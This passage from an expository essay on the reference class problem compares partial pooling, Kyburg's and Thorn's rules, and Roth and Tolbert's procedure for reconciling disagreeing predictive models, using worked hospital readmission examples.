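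Wallmann objects to the arbitrary groups for the same reason. People pick classes such as kidney patients because they think the shared attribute affects the outcome, and they are often right. Smoking rates in the United States vary strongly with age, education and poverty, and they would almost never vary this much across arbitrary groups of Americans.

Wallmann shows what can go wrong with an earlier method of Thorn's for cases where nobody has taken a sample. A company of 100 soldiers includes 25 non-commissioned officers, and its command unit has ten members. If either two or four of the ten are non-commissioned officers, the method gives a member of the unit a probability of about 27% of being one. If the possibilities are two and seven, the probability falls to about 20%. It falls even though one of the possible numbers is higher, because groups of ten with seven non-commissioned officers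 are so rare that the method gives that possibility almost no weight. Thorn accepts such results when the possible rates come from a count, but he agrees that the method is unsuitable when they come from a sample. He developed his newer method partly in response to Wallmann.

### A prior worth fifty patients

Wallmann's own solution is to use Bayes' theorem, with a prior that reflects how much rates really vary among the classes people use. Statisticians call this kind of compromise *partial pooling*. In its simplest form, the doctor acts as if she had already seen some kidney patients who came back at the hospital's general rate. If her prior is worth 50 patients, 6 of those imaginary patients came back, and her estimate is

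$$\frac{6+5}{50+20}=\frac{11}{70}$$

or about 16%. This is the Johnson–Carnap rule again, except that the imaginary cases have a rate of 12% instead of 50%.

The number 50 is a claim about the world. It corresponds to thinking that the rates in classes like this one have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points around 12%. If classes differ more than that, the doctor should give her own calls more weight:

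| What the prior is worth | Standard deviation of rates between classes (points) | Estimate if 5 of 20 came back | Estimate if 50 of 200 came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 patients | 9.8 | 21% | 24% |
| 50 patients | 4.6 | 16% | 22% |
| 500 patients | 1.5 | 12.5% | 16% |

She could get a suitable number by comparing the rates for patients with heart disease, diabetes, asthma and other illnesses to see how widely they vary. Wallmann suggests doing something similar for direct inferences in general, but he leaves the details to further research. Kyburg, in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, accepted the use of Bayes' theorem where the necessary distribution is known. A hospital comes close to knowing it if it has kept good records on other illnesses, but not if it just picks 50 because that sounds reasonable.

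Pooling gives odd results when the narrow class is unlike the classes that supplied the prior. Suppose surgeons left a swab inside each of 20 patients and all 20 came back. The formula gives the next such patient a 26/70, or 37%, chance of coming back, although any surgeon would expect her to. Using this prior means assuming that a swab left inside a patient affects her chance of coming back about as much as a typical illness does.

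The three methods respond quite differently if two more of the kidney patients came back:

| Method | 5 of 20 came back | 7 of 20 came back |
|---|---|---|
| Kyburg's rules, with 95% ranges | 12% | 15% to 59% |
| Thorn's expected frequency | 17% to 23% | 25% to 33% |
| Pooling, with a prior worth 50 patients | 16% | 19% |

Pooling seems the best choice for kidney disease, because it uses both rates and its estimate changes gradually as the evidence does. It also requires the doctor to state how much she thinks classes differ, which others can check. Kyburg's rules avoid this judgement by discarding either the broad rate or the sample.

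### Predictions for everyone at once

Hospitals often use statistical or machine-learning models to produce a probability for each of thousands of patients. A *model* here is any rule that gives each person a number between 0 and 1, based on what the hospital has recorded about that person. Roth and Tolbert argue that a hospital with enough data can't have two equally good models that disagree about most of its patients, although the problem of choosing a class might suggest otherwise.

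A model is *consistent* with a class, to within a margin $\varepsilon$, if its average prediction for members of the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the rate at which the outcome occurs in it. If a model's predictions for kidney patients average 15% and 25% of those patients come back, it is not consistent with that class to within five points. A model is *multicalibrated* for a collection of classes if it is consistent with all of them. The classes can overlap, so nobody has to choose between smokers and runners for a patient who is both. Computer scientists showed in 2018 that such a model always exists and that one can find it with a reasonable amount of data, provided none of the classes is too rare.

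But multicalibration doesn't determine the predictions. Suppose that each of the groups below contains a quarter of a hospital's patients, and that 20% of men, 20% of women, 20% of younger patients and 20% of older patients come back.

| Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 10% | 30% |
| Younger women | 30% | 10% |
| Older men | 30% | 10% |
| Older women | 10% | 30% |

Each model's predictions average 20% for men, for women, for the young and for the old, so both models are consistent with the observed frequencies in all four classes, even though their predictions for every patient differ by 20 percentage points.

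Roth and Tolbert use the disagreement itself to make a new class. The procedure comes from Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, and works like this:

1. Find the patients about whom the models differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Separate those for whom A's prediction is higher from those for whom B's is higher, and take a group that is large enough to check.
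2. Find out how many patients in that group came back. The models' average predictions for the group are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than $\varepsilon/2$.
3. Correct the model that is wrong by adding or subtracting the same amount for everybody in the group, so that its average is right.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than $\varepsilon$ about only a small share of patients.

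In the example, A's predictions for younger women and older men average 30%, and B's average 10%. If 28% of these patients came back, B's predictions for them go up by 18 points. For younger men and older women, B's predictions average 30%, and if 12% came back, those predictions go down by 18 points. B now gives 28% and 12% where A gives 30% and 10%, and no patient's two predictions differ by more than two points.

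The procedure has to end because every correction makes a model more accurate. Accuracy is measured here by the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, the same penalty that Thorn used to defend narrow classes. Correcting an error of $d$ in a share $s$ of the patients reduces this penalty by $s \times d^2$. B's two corrections each reduce its penalty by $0.5\times 0.18^2$, together lowering it from 0.186 to 0.154. Since the penalty can't go below zero, only a limited number of corrections of a given size are possible.

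Roth and Tolbert consider the case where the penalty starts at 0.1 or less and $\varepsilon$ is five percentage points. They calculate that it takes about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 people with known outcomes to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the final models differ by more than five points for at most 5% of people. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how many facts the hospital records about each patient, but it rises steeply with the precision required, growing about elevenfold when $\varepsilon$ is halved.

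Those two figures show only the rough scale, because they leave out constant multipliers. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the theorem that includes the multiplier for the number of rounds. In the same case, the worst-case limit is 25,600 rounds. But when Behzad and colleagues ran the procedure on five standard datasets, on subjects such as reoffending and credit, pairs of models with similar accuracy soon agreed on nearly all their predictions.

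### Agreement about most people

None of this determines the probability for a particular person. Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. They compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God picked half the days at random, before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the others. Weather records would look the same in both worlds. Two forecasters who both say 50% agree, even if every day's true probability is 0 or 1.

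The final models may also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine one such person, a man called Kasey, and suggest that because these cases are rare, an institution can give them more attention. It could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person. This policy is sensible, but it doesn't show which prediction about Kasey is right.

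The procedure is especially likely to leave small classes unchecked. If only 4% of the hospital's patients had kidney disease, one model could give them all 12% and another 25%, and the procedure could stop without comparing those predictions with the outcomes. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would make the procedure check these predictions, but the hospital would need data on many more patients, which the doctor lacked to begin with.

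*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people construct probabilities with models and there is no unique true probability to find. With this answer, as with Hájek's similar one, we still don't know which probability to act on when two models give different probabilities for Kasey.

Roth and Tolbert also reject the philosopher Oliver Buchholz's suggestion that deep neural networks can overcome the problem in some cases. These networks can learn from a very large number of recorded facts without *overfitting*, or treating chance features of the data as real patterns. Buchholz thinks they can therefore use very narrow classes and still predict reliably. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same people, so the data do not determine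 one right class for each person.

This is good evidence against the idea that a network finds *the* probability for an individual, but weaker evidence against the claim that networks predict well, since two models can both be accurate on average while disagreeing about many people. It also doesn't contradict Roth and Tolbert's own theorem. Ordinary training looks for the best model of a fixed form, such as a network with a certain number of layers, and several models may be equally good. The reconciliation procedure can turn these into more accurate models of a different form.

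Every check in the procedure compares predictions with outcomes in the data, so the procedure's guarantee covers only the population from which the data are a random sample. Roth and colleagues assume that this is the population of interest, and note that otherwise the models may still disagree about many people. Models can also agree because they share the same error. Two models of vaccination fitted to the Facebook survey of May 2021 could agree about almost everybody and both overestimate the vaccination rate by about 17 percentage points.
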